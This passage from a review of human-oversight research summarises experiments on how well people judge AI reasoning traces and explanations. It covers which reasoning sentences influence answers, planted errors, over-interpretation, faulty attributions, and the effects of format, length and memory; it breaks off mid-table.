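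Education and experience made no detectable difference to people's scores. People with a background in science or technology scored 28 per cent, and people without one scored 30. Those with a bachelor's degree scored 28 per cent, and those with a master's scored 29. Scores were also unrelated to how often people used AI or how well they expected to do, and spending longer on a question did not help. These comparisons might have missed real differences, because nearly everyone scored close to chance and only 12 participants had never come across reasoning text before. People did better on text from DeepSeek-R1, scoring 38 per cent, than on text from Qwen3-32B, where they scored 21 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

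### Whether deletion measures dependence

The main objection to this test is that deleting a sentence may not measure what readers mean when they say one step depends on another. Readers usually mean that the later step uses information from the earlier one. But if the model has the same information from somewhere else, deleting the sentence changes nothing.

This seems to have happened in a problem where Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20. The target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Most participants chose the sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep, and the test marked them wrong because the crucial sentence was "Seattle has 20 sheep." The calculation uses both facts, but the model had repeated the comparison in the sentence just before the target, so it could do without the earlier mention.

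Deleting a sentence can also change the text that follows for reasons that have little to do with the argument. In a problem about buying glasses at a discount, the model calculates a total and then writes "Wait, is that right?" The crucial sentence was the opening remark, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model went straight to its conclusion. Most participants instead thought that the doubt depended on the calculation of the discounted price. The opening may have set a hesitant tone, but few people would call it a reason to doubt the total.

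*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a similar problem with cutting reasoning text short. The researchers identified steps around which the model's probability of giving its answer jumped sharply. They expected cutting the text at these steps to be especially damaging, but found the opposite. One explanation they suggest is that the remaining text was enough for the model to work out the answer again.

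Other researchers have avoided deletion or have not scored dependence. In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), people check whether each step correctly lists "all and only" the earlier steps it depends on, which is dependence in the reader's sense. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) did not mark people's answers about dependence as right or wrong because they found dependence hard to define unambiguously.

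In defence of the deletion test, its instructions defined "crucial" exactly, and the hint showed participants what the deletion had done. The test also measures something overseers care about. If an AI agent writes that it is worried about a customer's privacy and then leaves a file alone, the overseer wants to know whether the worry affected the action. The researchers conclude that people systematically misinterpret reasoning text, but the results better support the narrower conclusion that people who follow an argument still can't tell by reading it which sentences influenced the model. The test covered only simple maths, single sentences and two models.

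### Newer models and planted mistakes

Nobody appears to have repeated the deletion test on newer models. The closest study, by Lim and colleagues, used text from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. They showed 50 people, recruited through classes at their university, six formats of reasoning for the same problem, including plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller sub-problems.

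In a study by Lim and colleagues, participants picked out the step that led most directly to the answer and the step that added an important supporting fact. Depending on the format, agreement between participants ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 for the first and from 0.05 to 0.48 for the second, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If readers can't agree on which steps matter, many of them must be wrong, though these scores don't show whether anyone was right about the model.

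Interviews in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) suggest that readers disagree because they pay attention to different things. Some checked the model's initial plan, some looked for key assumptions or results, and others watched for signs of difficulty such as repetition. Many found the text too long and lost track when the model corrected itself, a problem that designers of interactive displays try to solve.

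Lim and colleagues also tested whether people could judge the reasoning by planting a single mistake, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the texts and asking participants to locate the error, if there was one. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people found the right step 95.5 per cent of the time and raised a false alarm on 7.7 per cent of the correct texts. With the plan format, they found 57.1 per cent of the mistakes and raised false alarms on 19.2 per cent of the correct texts. The plan format was still the most popular overall, so people's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them catch errors, as in Buçinca and colleagues' experiments with food.

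The sub-problem format had the highest rate of false alarms, at 20.8 per cent, although more people chose it than any other as the best for locating errors. Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the gap between 7.7 and 20.8 per cent comes to at most about seven answers. The tests also differed slightly between formats, since the researchers planted mistakes in factual questions for only two formats.

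Planted mistakes are also easier to deal with than real ones because the reader can usually find them by checking the text against the problem. In another experiment, where people could not check the AI's answer, reasoning text made them more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong. Only a display that gave arguments both for and against the answer helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

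### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Readers also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support, even when it is accurate and they understand its contents. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 adults from a British online panel, about four in five of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The task involved a system that people might use at home to estimate their risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI).

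Each participant saw four types of explanation, each about a different disease and a different person. They then judged two statements per explanation as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled one statement but left the other open, so the right answer to the second was "cannot infer". For example, one explanation showed how important each measurement was to the model overall. An open statement for this explanation was that raising a person's BMI and insulin would increase their predicted risk. The importance scores show how much the model uses these measurements, but not whether higher values raise or lower the predicted risk.

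The table gives the share of correct answers. For open statements, Xuan and colleagues report an exact figure only for counterfactuals. The approximate figures follow from their regression coefficients.

| Type of explanation | What it leaves open | Correct on the settled statement | Correct on the open statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of how the result changes as two factors vary | How important the two factors are | 85% | about 24% |
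| Overall importance scores | How a factor affects one person's result | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | How important the changed factors are | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as a tree diagram or an equation | The combined effect of several factors | 50% | about 27% |

Guessing among the three possible answers would give 33 per cent. On the open statements, people scored lower than that for every type of explanation except the counterfactual, so they were making the same kind of mistake and not just guessing. The two types that people understood best also misled them most. The researchers had picked only two of the model's seven measurements, at random, for the chart. A statement about whether these two were the most influential of the seven was therefore unsupported, but many participants did not reject it.

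Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On the settled statements, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. But on the open statements, people who over-interpreted the explanation were more confident than those who did not. The difference on the open statements was statistically significant for the overall importance scores and for the model itself, but not for the chart or the counterfactual. Doing well on the settled statements did not make people better at the open ones.

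Part of the effect may come from the test. People may hesitate to choose "cannot infer" because they expect a question to have an answer. Some of the open statements also fit common knowledge, since most people have heard that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes. But an overseer who fills a gap in an explanation with common knowledge makes the same mistake and won't notice if the system has learned something unusual.

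A simple way to reduce misunderstanding is to add a warning, such as a note that the explanation applies only to this patient. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* that warnings can't cover everything an explanation leaves out, and that letting users explore freely doesn't ensure they learn what they need. The paper proposes showing two explanations that correct each other.

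One example is a system that predicts the risk of a heart attack. If a feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most, a patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual prevents this mistake by showing that a small drop in blood pressure together with more exercise would change the result. Shown alone, though, the counterfactual could suggest that blood pressure and exercise matter most, a mistake that the feature attribution prevents.

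To choose pairs, the researchers define the information gained from adding explanation Y to explanation X:

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount that the two explanations share. A good second explanation adds a lot of new information but still overlaps with the first, because readers can't connect explanations that share nothing. For instance, a counterfactual about one person is only loosely related to scores for the model as a whole. If the explanations overlap too much, as when a decision rule accompanies a counterfactual, the reader does extra work for little benefit.

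The formula is more a guide to thinking about pairs of explanations than a way to calculate the best pair, because there is no standard way to measure H. The researchers had not yet tested the pairs on users. A second explanation also takes time to read and could cause new misunderstandings.

### Explanations that are partly wrong

In the experiments by Xuan and colleagues, the explanations were accurate and the mistakes came from the readers. Real attribution methods often only approximate the system, and overseers usually can't tell how closely. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made explanations wrong by known amounts to find out how much this affects understanding. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

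The participants were 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited from an online panel. They saw wavy lines and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each one in class A or class B. Each line contained a peak or a valley at a random position, covering 15 per cent of its length, and the AI labelled lines with a peak as A and lines with a valley as B. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of a similar size, so participants needed an explanation to know where to look. Shading showed which part of the line the AI had supposedly relied on, but participants still had to work out what mattered in that part.

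For one group, the shading was centred on the true region. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped with that region by 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Each person had 20 practice rounds, in which they learned the AI's answer after every prediction, and then 20 test rounds without feedback. The table shows the average test score (guessing would give 50 per cent) and the number of people who could describe the rule afterwards.

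| Overlap with the true region | People | Average correct predictions | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than with fully correct shading. At 85 per cent it dropped by 6.6 percentage points, but this result was inconclusive, as the uncertainty ran from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Since accuracy hardly changed between 70 and 55 per cent, Baer and colleagues suggest that there is a threshold above 70 per cent, below which further errors make little difference. A simpler possibility is that people in the 70 per cent group were already close to guessing, so their scores had little room to fall.

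Results also varied widely between people, which the averages do not show. With fully correct shading, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 test lines correctly, while many others stayed near 50 per cent. At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. People therefore needed an accurate explanation to do well in this task, but having one was often not enough. When asked what the AI was looking for, some people described only the shading and not the line.

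People who predicted well did not always describe the rule correctly. Of the 23 who predicted well with fully correct shading, 12 described the rule, nine described a different one, and two reported no pattern. Some of the 11 who did not describe it may have understood the rule without being able to put it into words, which is hard for an abstract shape. Others may have learned to respond to the shaded part without knowing what they were responding to. An overseer who has to explain a decision to someone else needs to be able to both predict well and describe the rule.

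People's sense of how well they understood the AI was a poor warning that something was wrong. In the group with fully correct shading, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the groups with 70 and 55 per cent overlap, 40 and 37 per cent still agreed, although hardly anyone in those groups could predict its answers. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the shading was fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), and mostly did not correlate with it otherwise.

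The experiment had no group without shading, so it can't show whether a badly placed explanation is worse than none. Its simulated AI always followed the true rule, but overseers often face the opposite problem, where an accurate explanation reveals a bad rule, as with the classifier that relied on snow to recognise wolves.

### Which systems people can predict

Sometimes the difficulty lies in the system more than in the explanation. A system may behave in a way that people can't easily turn into a mental model. Popowski and colleagues argue that people can predict an algorithm accurately if, and only if, it meets three criteria, one for each stage of building a mental model:

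- **Available** means that the idea behind the algorithm comes to mind easily. Ranking social media posts by likes is available because the number of likes appears on every post. Ranking them by the share of commas in their punctuation is not, because hardly anyone would think of it.
- **Compact** means that people can treat the algorithm's behaviour as one idea. Likes, views and reposts can form a single idea, such as engagement. An algorithm that favours good writing in popular posts and bad writing in unpopular ones is hard to think of in this way.
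- **Aligned** means that the person and the algorithm get the same results when they apply the idea. An algorithm that is supposed to find caring posts but often picks the wrong ones is not aligned. Neither is one that ranks posts by how funny they are, if the reader has a different sense of humour.

All three depend on the person as well as the algorithm. A set of symptoms may be one idea to a doctor and a long list to a patient.

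To test the theory, the researchers showed 1,250 Americans a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining how the ranking worked. After practising with feedback, participants saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Participants were right 85 per cent of the time for the five algorithms that met all three criteria and 54 per cent for the others. Accuracy was at least 79.6 per cent for each of the five and at most 61.6 per cent for each of the others.

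Technical complexity made little difference to whether people could predict a ranking. They could predict a large language model's ranking of texts by writing quality, but not a ranking based on a simple count of first-person pronouns. If this holds for other systems, developers may be able to make an AI system predictable by having it follow an idea its overseers already know, without making it simpler inside.

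The evidence does not establish that the criteria are both necessary and sufficient. The researchers decided which algorithms met which criteria, and chose clear-cut examples. They made several algorithms unaligned by adding random noise to the ranking, and no one can fully predict noise, even if they understand the rest of the algorithm. All the algorithms ranked political posts, so the theory still needs testing in areas such as medicine or hiring.

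Participants mostly struggled to find the right idea, not to apply it. Only 133 of the 1,250 described the algorithm correctly or nearly so, and 125 of those 133 had one of the five predictable algorithms. Participants who described it completely were right on 97.5 per cent of the pairs. Those who couldn't find the right idea fell back on familiar ones. In groups whose algorithm ignored likes, views and similar signals, 44 per cent of people believed it used them. An explanation that names the real factor might help, but the experiment did not test this.

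Some participants predicted an algorithm's behaviour well despite misunderstanding how it worked. The algorithm shown to one participant combined likes, retweets and views. She thought it put shorter posts first, yet 87 per cent of her predictions were right, presumably because length correlated with the real signals in those posts. An overseer could likewise learn to predict an AI system while misunderstanding it, and would discover the mistake only in cases where the correlation behind their predictions no longer held.

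## How text, charts, speech, interaction and length change understanding

An overseer can receive the same explanation of an AI system's decision as a chart, a paragraph, a spoken message or an interactive diagram. Experiments have produced conflicting results about which format people understand best. One reason is that changing the format usually changes the information too. Another is that some researchers test comprehension, some count correct decisions, and others only ask people how clear they found the explanation. Most participants were students, professionals or members of online panels, and none of the experiments was designed to test people who oversee AI for a living.

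### Charts and text for the same cancer risk

QCancer is an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from factors such as age, smoking and symptoms. Rago, Palfi and colleagues compared three explanations of its estimates in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024). One of their invented patients, Joyce, is a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion and difficulty swallowing. QCancer estimates her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9 per cent.

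The researchers calculated feature attributions with two methods. The simpler one, Occlusion-1, sets one factor to a healthy default and records how the estimate changes:

attribution of a factor = patient's risk − risk with that factor at its default

Under Occlusion-1, Joyce's estimated risk would drop by about 30.8 percentage points, to roughly 1 per cent, without the difficulty swallowing. The other method, SHAP, repeats this kind of comparison for many combinations of the other factors and takes a weighted average. SHAP is hard to explain in everyday words, but its values add up to the gap between the patient's risk and a healthy person's. Joyce's six Occlusion-1 values add up to about 108 points, more than three times her whole risk, so a reader who adds up the bars gets a meaningless total.

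Participants saw SHAP values as a chart, and Occlusion-1 values either as a chart or as sentences such as "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%". The researchers did not write a text version of SHAP because they saw no way to make one both faithful and easy to follow. Each participant judged the SHAP chart for two patients and one Occlusion-1 format for two patients. The table gives participants' average rating, from 0 to 10, of how well they thought they understood the explanation.

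| Audience | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 members of the public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| 69 medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

The public rated the text clearer than either chart. The students rated it clearer than the SHAP chart, but rated the text and chart versions of Occlusion-1 about equally clear.

Participants took the comprehension test on a new page, with the explanation out of view. They chose which of four sentences correctly described what a factor's percentage meant, so guessing would give 25 per cent. Converted from the odds in the paper, the public's scores were about 32 per cent for SHAP and 24 per cent for Occlusion-1. The students' scores were about 24 per cent for SHAP and 39 per cent for Occlusion-1, and only the 39 per cent was clearly better than guessing. There was no reliable difference between the two methods. Rago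 and colleagues pooled the two Occlusion-1 formats because the right answer was the same for both, so the test can't show whether text improved comprehension or only felt clearer.

Most participants could still name the factor with the largest number. Among the public, 72 per cent got at least three of the four answers right, as did 86 per cent of the students. They could find the longest bar without knowing what its length meant. An overseer in that position could tell a colleague that difficulty swallowing mattered most, but not what the algorithm would have estimated without it. The researchers acknowledge that the test may have been too hard, and the correct description of SHAP does take some effort to read.

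Ratings from other settings also favour text. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), people rated an AI's diagnosis as more understandable with a written report (3.70) or a chatbot (3.67) than with no explanation (3.24). They also found the report more complete than a box drawn around part of the image (2.91) or a heat map (2.03). The heat map also did badly for speed, at 2.06 against 3.36 for the box, so people's ratings of visual explanations can vary widely with the design.

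Wang (2026), in *Is explanation the cure?*, compared explanations of how a film recommender works in general, why it chose a particular film, and both together. One combined explanation said that the system compares films with the user's profile and that this science-fiction film was a 75 per cent fit. The combined explanations produced the highest scores for both tested and self-rated understanding.

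The combined text raised trust in the recommender slightly, but the gain disappeared when illustrations accompanied it. Eye tracking showed that people looked at the plain and illustrated versions for about the same time. Wang suggests that poorly matched pictures take up working memory that readers need for the text. The pictures accompanied the text rather than replacing it, so the result provides little evidence about charts that present the numbers themselves.

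### Adding text to a chart

A language model could describe charts for people who struggle to read them. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, collected seven published visual explanations, including a heat map on a circuit board and a chart of what drives credit risk. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote a text for each one that covered what the AI being explained was for, how to read the picture, what it showed and what that meant in practice.

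The 128 participants, from an online panel, saw each of the seven pictures with and without the text, in random order, and rated their agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. The text raised the average rating from 3.61 to 3.96, and a similar rating of trust in the model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose in all seven cases, and people with the least experience of such explanations gained most. Only 75 of the 128 passed every check on attention and honesty, but restricting the analysis to them did not change the conclusions.

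Nobody checked whether the participants understood more. Some of the texts also contained information that could raise trust without improving understanding. The circuit board text ended by mentioning that heat maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 per cent in an earlier study. A reader could reasonably trust the system more after learning this and still misread the heat map.

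Truss and colleagues calculated that the rise in self-rated understanding accounts for about 0.24 of the 0.26-point rise in trust. This doesn't establish that understanding came first, because the same person gave both ratings and the experiment changed only the text. When a language model writes the description, the overseer also has a second AI output that may be wrong.

### Speech

Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, compared AI explanations given as speech, text, charts and two combinations of these. A sixth group had no AI help. The study used 40 statements from fact-checking websites, divided equally into four levels from not credible to credible. Each of 375 people from an online panel rated the credibility of four statements on a scale from 1 to 100. An answer counted as correct if it fell in the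 quarter of the scale that matched the statement's level.

| Help given | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 34.1% |
| Charts | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Text and charts | 49.6% |
| Speech and charts | 55.3% |
| Speech | 55.6% |

People given only charts did not do significantly better than people given no help. Adding text or speech to the charts raised accuracy, but people given these combinations did no better than people given text or speech alone. Trust and usability ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

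Words may have had an advantage over charts because the text and the recording both opened with a sentence giving the system's verdict, for example that the claim was somewhat credible. The charts showed the estimated probability that the claim was true, how many web articles supported or opposed it, and how credible the sources were, but left out the verdict, so readers had to turn a percentage into a judgement themselves.

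The researchers in this experiment also set the system's figures to match the fact-checkers' labels, so the system was always right and accuracy meant agreeing with it. Participants' accuracy rose from 35.5 per cent on the first statement to 63.2 per cent on the fourth, though the order was random, which suggests that people were learning to go along with the system. Robbemond and colleagues conclude that explanations improve decisions, but every group with an explanation also got the AI's assessment and the comparison group got neither, so the improvement could come entirely from the assessment.

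A persuasive format is a disadvantage when the AI makes mistakes. In an experiment on chest X-rays, 85 healthcare practitioners received AI advice that was wrong in about 30 per cent of cases. Text explanations led them to rely on the advice too much, but adding a heat map reduced this. The wording that made people accurate when the AI was always right would probably have led them to accept this system's errors.

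Evidence on speech is otherwise thin. The title of Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability*, might suggest an experiment with listeners, but they ran a computer simulation with no human participants. It generated 360 artificial explanations and scored each with formulas, including

comprehension efficiency = share of information retained ÷ cognitive load

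in which cognitive load grows with the length and complexity of the message. Text came out as more efficient, and voice produced trust closer to the AI's actual reliability. These results follow from the values that the researchers chose for memory, load and trust. They are predictions that someone could test on people.

Speech could help a person watching several drones because it leaves their eyes free, but it is gone once played unless the listener can replay it. The credibility experiment tested neither point, as participants had only one thing to attend to.

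### Interactive displays of reasoning text

Long reasoning text is tiring to check, so designers have tried letting readers step through it. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, compared ordinary reasoning text with three interactive displays of the same steps. One showed the text a step at a time, with matching quantities in the same colour. Another turned the steps into simple program code. The third drew them as a graph, with a box for each quantity and lines for the calculations that connect them.

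Each of the 125 participants, all undergraduates, used one display to check ten solutions to school maths problems. Nine of the solutions contained an error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a mistaken unit conversion. Students decided whether each solution was right and, if not, gave the number of the faulty step.

| Display | Right verdict on the solution | Found the faulty step | Average time per solution |
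|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The column of verdicts is a poor measure of oversight because nine in ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong without reading it would score 90 per cent, higher than any group. Each student also saw only one correct solution, which is too few to measure false alarms.

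The faulty step is much harder to find by luck, because the solutions had between four and seven steps. People found it significantly more often with each of the three interactive displays than with ordinary text. The three displays did not differ significantly on the verdicts, and the graph's lead in finding the step was about five or six points. No two displays differed significantly in time. The quickest and slowest groups were less than seven seconds apart, while individual times varied by around 40 seconds.

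Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for verdicts, for finding the step and for time. Three different measures are unlikely to produce the same value, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The paper reports separate figures for the comparisons between pairs of displays.

It is also unclear which part of the displays helped. Unlike the ordinary text, all three put the problem next to the reasoning, summarised the key numbers and used colour to link quantities. A student looking for a misread number could check it against the summary, so ordinary text with a good summary beside it might have done nearly as well.

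Ordinary text is not always hard to check either. In a study by Lim and colleagues, readers found nearly all the planted mistakes in plain step-by-step reasoning, though the study used fewer kinds of mistakes than the nine here.

Real reasoning text is much longer and messier than these solutions. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses unedited text from DeepSeek-R1. A second language model divides the text into four phases (defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it, and giving the final answer), labels the parts and summarises each one. The reader sees the summaries first and clicks through to the original text. In the paper's example, the reasoning model works out how much more money Betty needs to buy a wallet. It reaches the answer of $5 early, then checks the arithmetic, rereads the question and solves it again with algebra, getting $5 each time. The display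 groups all of this repetition under one heading.

Eighteen people recruited through a university mailing list each used ordinary text, a timeline and a layout of nested boxes, with a different problem for each format. They described the model's strategy in their own words, and two researchers scored the descriptions from 0 to 2 without knowing which format each one was based on. The median score was 1.5 with the timeline and with the boxes, and 1 with ordinary text. The overall workload rating was significantly lower with the boxes (12.5) than with ordinary text (20.5). Time did not differ significantly.

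Participants probably described the strategy better partly because they could reword the summaries the second model had written. Similarly, both displays showed the share of the reasoning spent on checking, so people's estimates of that share were typically off by 0.3 percentage points with either display, compared with 14.6 with ordinary text. Identifying the step at which the model became confident was harder, and 13 people got it right with the boxes, 11 with ordinary text and 8 with the timeline.

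The displays did not make people better at judging whether the model's answer was right. Of the 18 people, 17 judged it correctly with ordinary text, 17 with the boxes and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy to check, so there was little room to improve. Felder and colleagues also say they make no claim about whether the text accurately reflects the model's internal processing. If a sentence had no influence on the answer, putting it in a box makes it easier to find but no more accurate as an account of how the model reached that answer. The second model may also summarise a step wrongly, so the display keeps the original text available.

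### Asking questions about an explanation

A system can also interact through conversation, offering a second explanation when the first falls short. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people, who looked at explanations of a credit decision. When an explanation did not contain something they wanted to know, they often invented a rule for reading it. Some, for example, took a steeper line to mean a more important factor. Giving them more explanations, through a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot, did not reliably correct the misreading, because they got an answer to their new question without learning what was wrong with their first reading.

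The researchers therefore built a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer each question. If it cannot, the chatbot says so, gives the reason, and then shows a different explanation that can.

The study included 316 people from an online panel, most of whom knew little about AI. Half saw a feature attribution, and the other half saw a line chart of how one person's score would change as a single factor varied. Within each half, one group had only the explanation, another could also ask a chatbot that stated the explanation's limits, and a third had the full chatbot. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

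| Explanation and question type | Explanation only | Chatbot that states the limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature attribution, not answerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Line chart, not answerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

For the line chart, the full chatbot also raised scores on the answerable questions by 13.4 points, so people had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often, which would have lowered those scores. The paper's overall scores for the feature attribution (49.3 per cent without a chatbot and 76.0 per cent with the full one) are four or five points higher than the separate figures imply, so the separate figures are safer to use.

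This is one of the few format experiments to test what people had learned after removing the help. The test came only minutes later, and the new applicants came with their own explanations, so people had to remember how to read an explanation, not what a particular one contained. Participants with a chatbot also spent about six minutes longer on the study and practised the kind of question used in the test, so an equally long written lesson might have worked too.

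People who had used the full chatbot did not rate the explanations as statistically significantly easier to understand than people who had not. People who had learned only the limits of the feature attribution rated it as less detailed than people who had no chatbot did. It is useful for an overseer to know an explanation's limits, but learning about them can make the explanation less satisfying.

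### How long an explanation should be

Writers of explanations for overseers must choose between brief and detailed messages, whether the subject is a drone alert or a diagnosis. A short message may omit the clue that would expose an error, while a long one may make that clue hard to notice.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 professionals judge a language model's answers to 15 questions from a widely used test of critical thinking. One question asks whether the statement that free speech is essential to democracy assumes that free speech has not always been part of democracy. Each answer contained an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion, and was 42 to 150 words long. Eight answers were correct. For the other seven, the researchers left the analysis unchanged but made the conclusion wrong.

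The researchers later divided the answers into thirds by length. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant judged an answer correctly, with uncertainty ranges in brackets.

| Length of answer | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42) | 72% (53–85) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71) | 81% (72–88) |
| Long | 31% (17–49) | 80% (54–93) |

When the model was right, the length of its answer made little difference. When it was wrong, people who read medium answers caught the error about half the time, which is about what they would achieve by guessing. People who read short or long answers caught it much less often and mostly accepted the model's conclusion.

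The evidence for the medium-length advantage is weak. There were only seven wrong answers, two or three at each length, so one unusually obvious error among the medium ones could produce the difference. Each length was also used for different questions, so nobody saw the same wrong answer in a short and a long version. The statistical model accounted for some questions being harder than others, but apparently not for some people being better judges, which can make the uncertainty ranges too narrow. Even as published, the ranges for short and medium answers overlap. Separating length from content would require showing many more people several versions of each answer, with different lengths but the same error.

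The results also don't transfer easily to other errors. The analysis in each wrong answer still supported the correct conclusion, so a careful reader could catch the mistake by noticing that the analysis did not match the stated conclusion. An error inside the analysis might be harder to find in a longer text for a different reason, because there is more to check.

Conversations outside the laboratory suggest that there may be no ideal length. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, analysed more than 84,000 conversations about money or health that volunteers in the United States had with ChatGPT and, much less often, Google's Gemini between July and October 2025. To find signs of difficulty, they looked for users who repeated or reworded an earlier request, or who asked for clarification after seeming to misunderstand.

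How hard an answer was depended on how its length, vocabulary and formatting combined. Longer answers were not consistently harder, nor were those with a more varied vocabulary or less formatting. In short answers, a more varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated requests, but this advantage shrank as answers got longer. The pattern was the same for money and health. Wang and colleagues compare this to a budget, because an answer that is already demanding in one way has less room to be demanding in others.

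People also showed fewer signs of trouble when they were looking up a fact than when they were comparing options, researching a subject or trying to learn something. An overseer reading an explanation is closer to the second group.

The analysis shows only associations. People may ask again because they want more, and a hard question may cause both a long answer and a confused user. The two signs also miss the most important failure in oversight, which is when someone misreads an answer and is satisfied with it. That person has no reason to ask again, so the conversation looks like a success.

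### Why the results conflict

The table lists two of the main differences between the experiments that compared displays. Given the missing sentence, Robbemond and colleagues' result for charts seems much weaker as evidence about charts themselves, and the same applies to most of the other comparisons.

| Study | What else changed with the format | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Rago and colleagues | SHAP and Occlusion-1 give different numbers | Self-rated understanding, then a comprehension test that pooled text and chart |
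| Robbemond and colleagues | Only text and speech included the verdict | Decisions, with an AI that was always right |
| Truss and colleagues | The added text contained new facts | Self-rated understanding and trust |
| Zhou and colleagues | The interactive displays added a summary and colours | Finding planted errors |
| Felder and colleagues | The displays added summaries by another model | Describing the reasoning, workload ratings and judging the answer |
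| Xuan and colleagues | The chatbot taught people what the explanation left out | Comprehension test after the chatbot had gone |
| Friedman and colleagues | Each length came with different questions | Judging whether the model was right |

A second reason is that people had to behave differently to do well in the two tasks. In the credibility experiment, they did well by accepting the system's answers, since they had no other evidence and the system was never wrong. In the maths experiment, they did well by distrusting it, since nine solutions in ten were wrong and they could prove it from what was on the screen. A format that makes the answer quick to grasp suits the first task, and one that lays out the steps suits the second. Overseers have to do both kinds of task, often in the same hour, so they should be wary of a format tested on only one.

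Ratings can also differ from test results, as they did for users of the full chatbot, and some studies collect only ratings. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* measures acceptance, trust and satisfaction, none of which shows what a clinician could correctly conclude from an explanation. Differences between readers also make results harder to interpret, because the best format can depend on expertise and age. The medical students in the cancer study were 22 on average.

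Most of these experiments left the explanation on the screen while people answered, so they did not measure recall. The cancer study hid it during the comprehension test, but the test came moments later and asked only what kind of number people had seen. *Explanation Navigator* removed the chatbot but kept an explanation in view. None of these studies asked people to reproduce an explanation from memory, so it is unclear whether the graph that was best for finding a faulty step is also the one an overseer could still describe the next day.

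## What overseers remember once the explanation is gone

Only a few researchers have tested what people remember of an AI explanation after it is taken away. They tested students and online panel members, none recruited as AI overseers, in the same session in which they read the explanation. In one other experiment, the memory test came about a week later, but it covered work that people had done with a chatbot.

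### An explanation designed for memory

*Incremental XAI* is the most direct test so far. Its researchers wanted an explanation that people could keep in their heads and that still described the AI well. Their AI predicts house prices from the number of bathrooms, the living area, a grade for building quality, and the age of the house. The explanation imitates the AI with a simple sum:

estimated price = adjustment + (factor × value) for each attribute

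If the factor for bathrooms is $17k, two bathrooms add $34k to the total. The adjustment is a fixed amount that brings the total to the right level.

One set of factors can't describe every house well. In the paper's opening example, a bathroom adds $17k to the price of a typical house but $68k to that of a large one, perhaps because large houses have luxury fittings. An incremental explanation gives the typical figure, then the extra $51k per bathroom for a large house. When the software fits the factors, a penalty on the size of these differences pushes many of them to zero, so the reader has fewer changes to learn.

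The researchers compared this with three alternatives. A global explanation uses the same factors for every house. A subglobal explanation has two complete sets of factors, one for typical houses and one for houses with at least 2,500 square feet of living area. A local explanation gives a new set for each house, fitted to similar houses. The table shows how many numbers a user would have to remember, including the adjustment, and the average difference between each explanation's price and the AI's.

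| Explanation | Numbers to remember | Average gap from the AI's price |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 5 | $68.4k |
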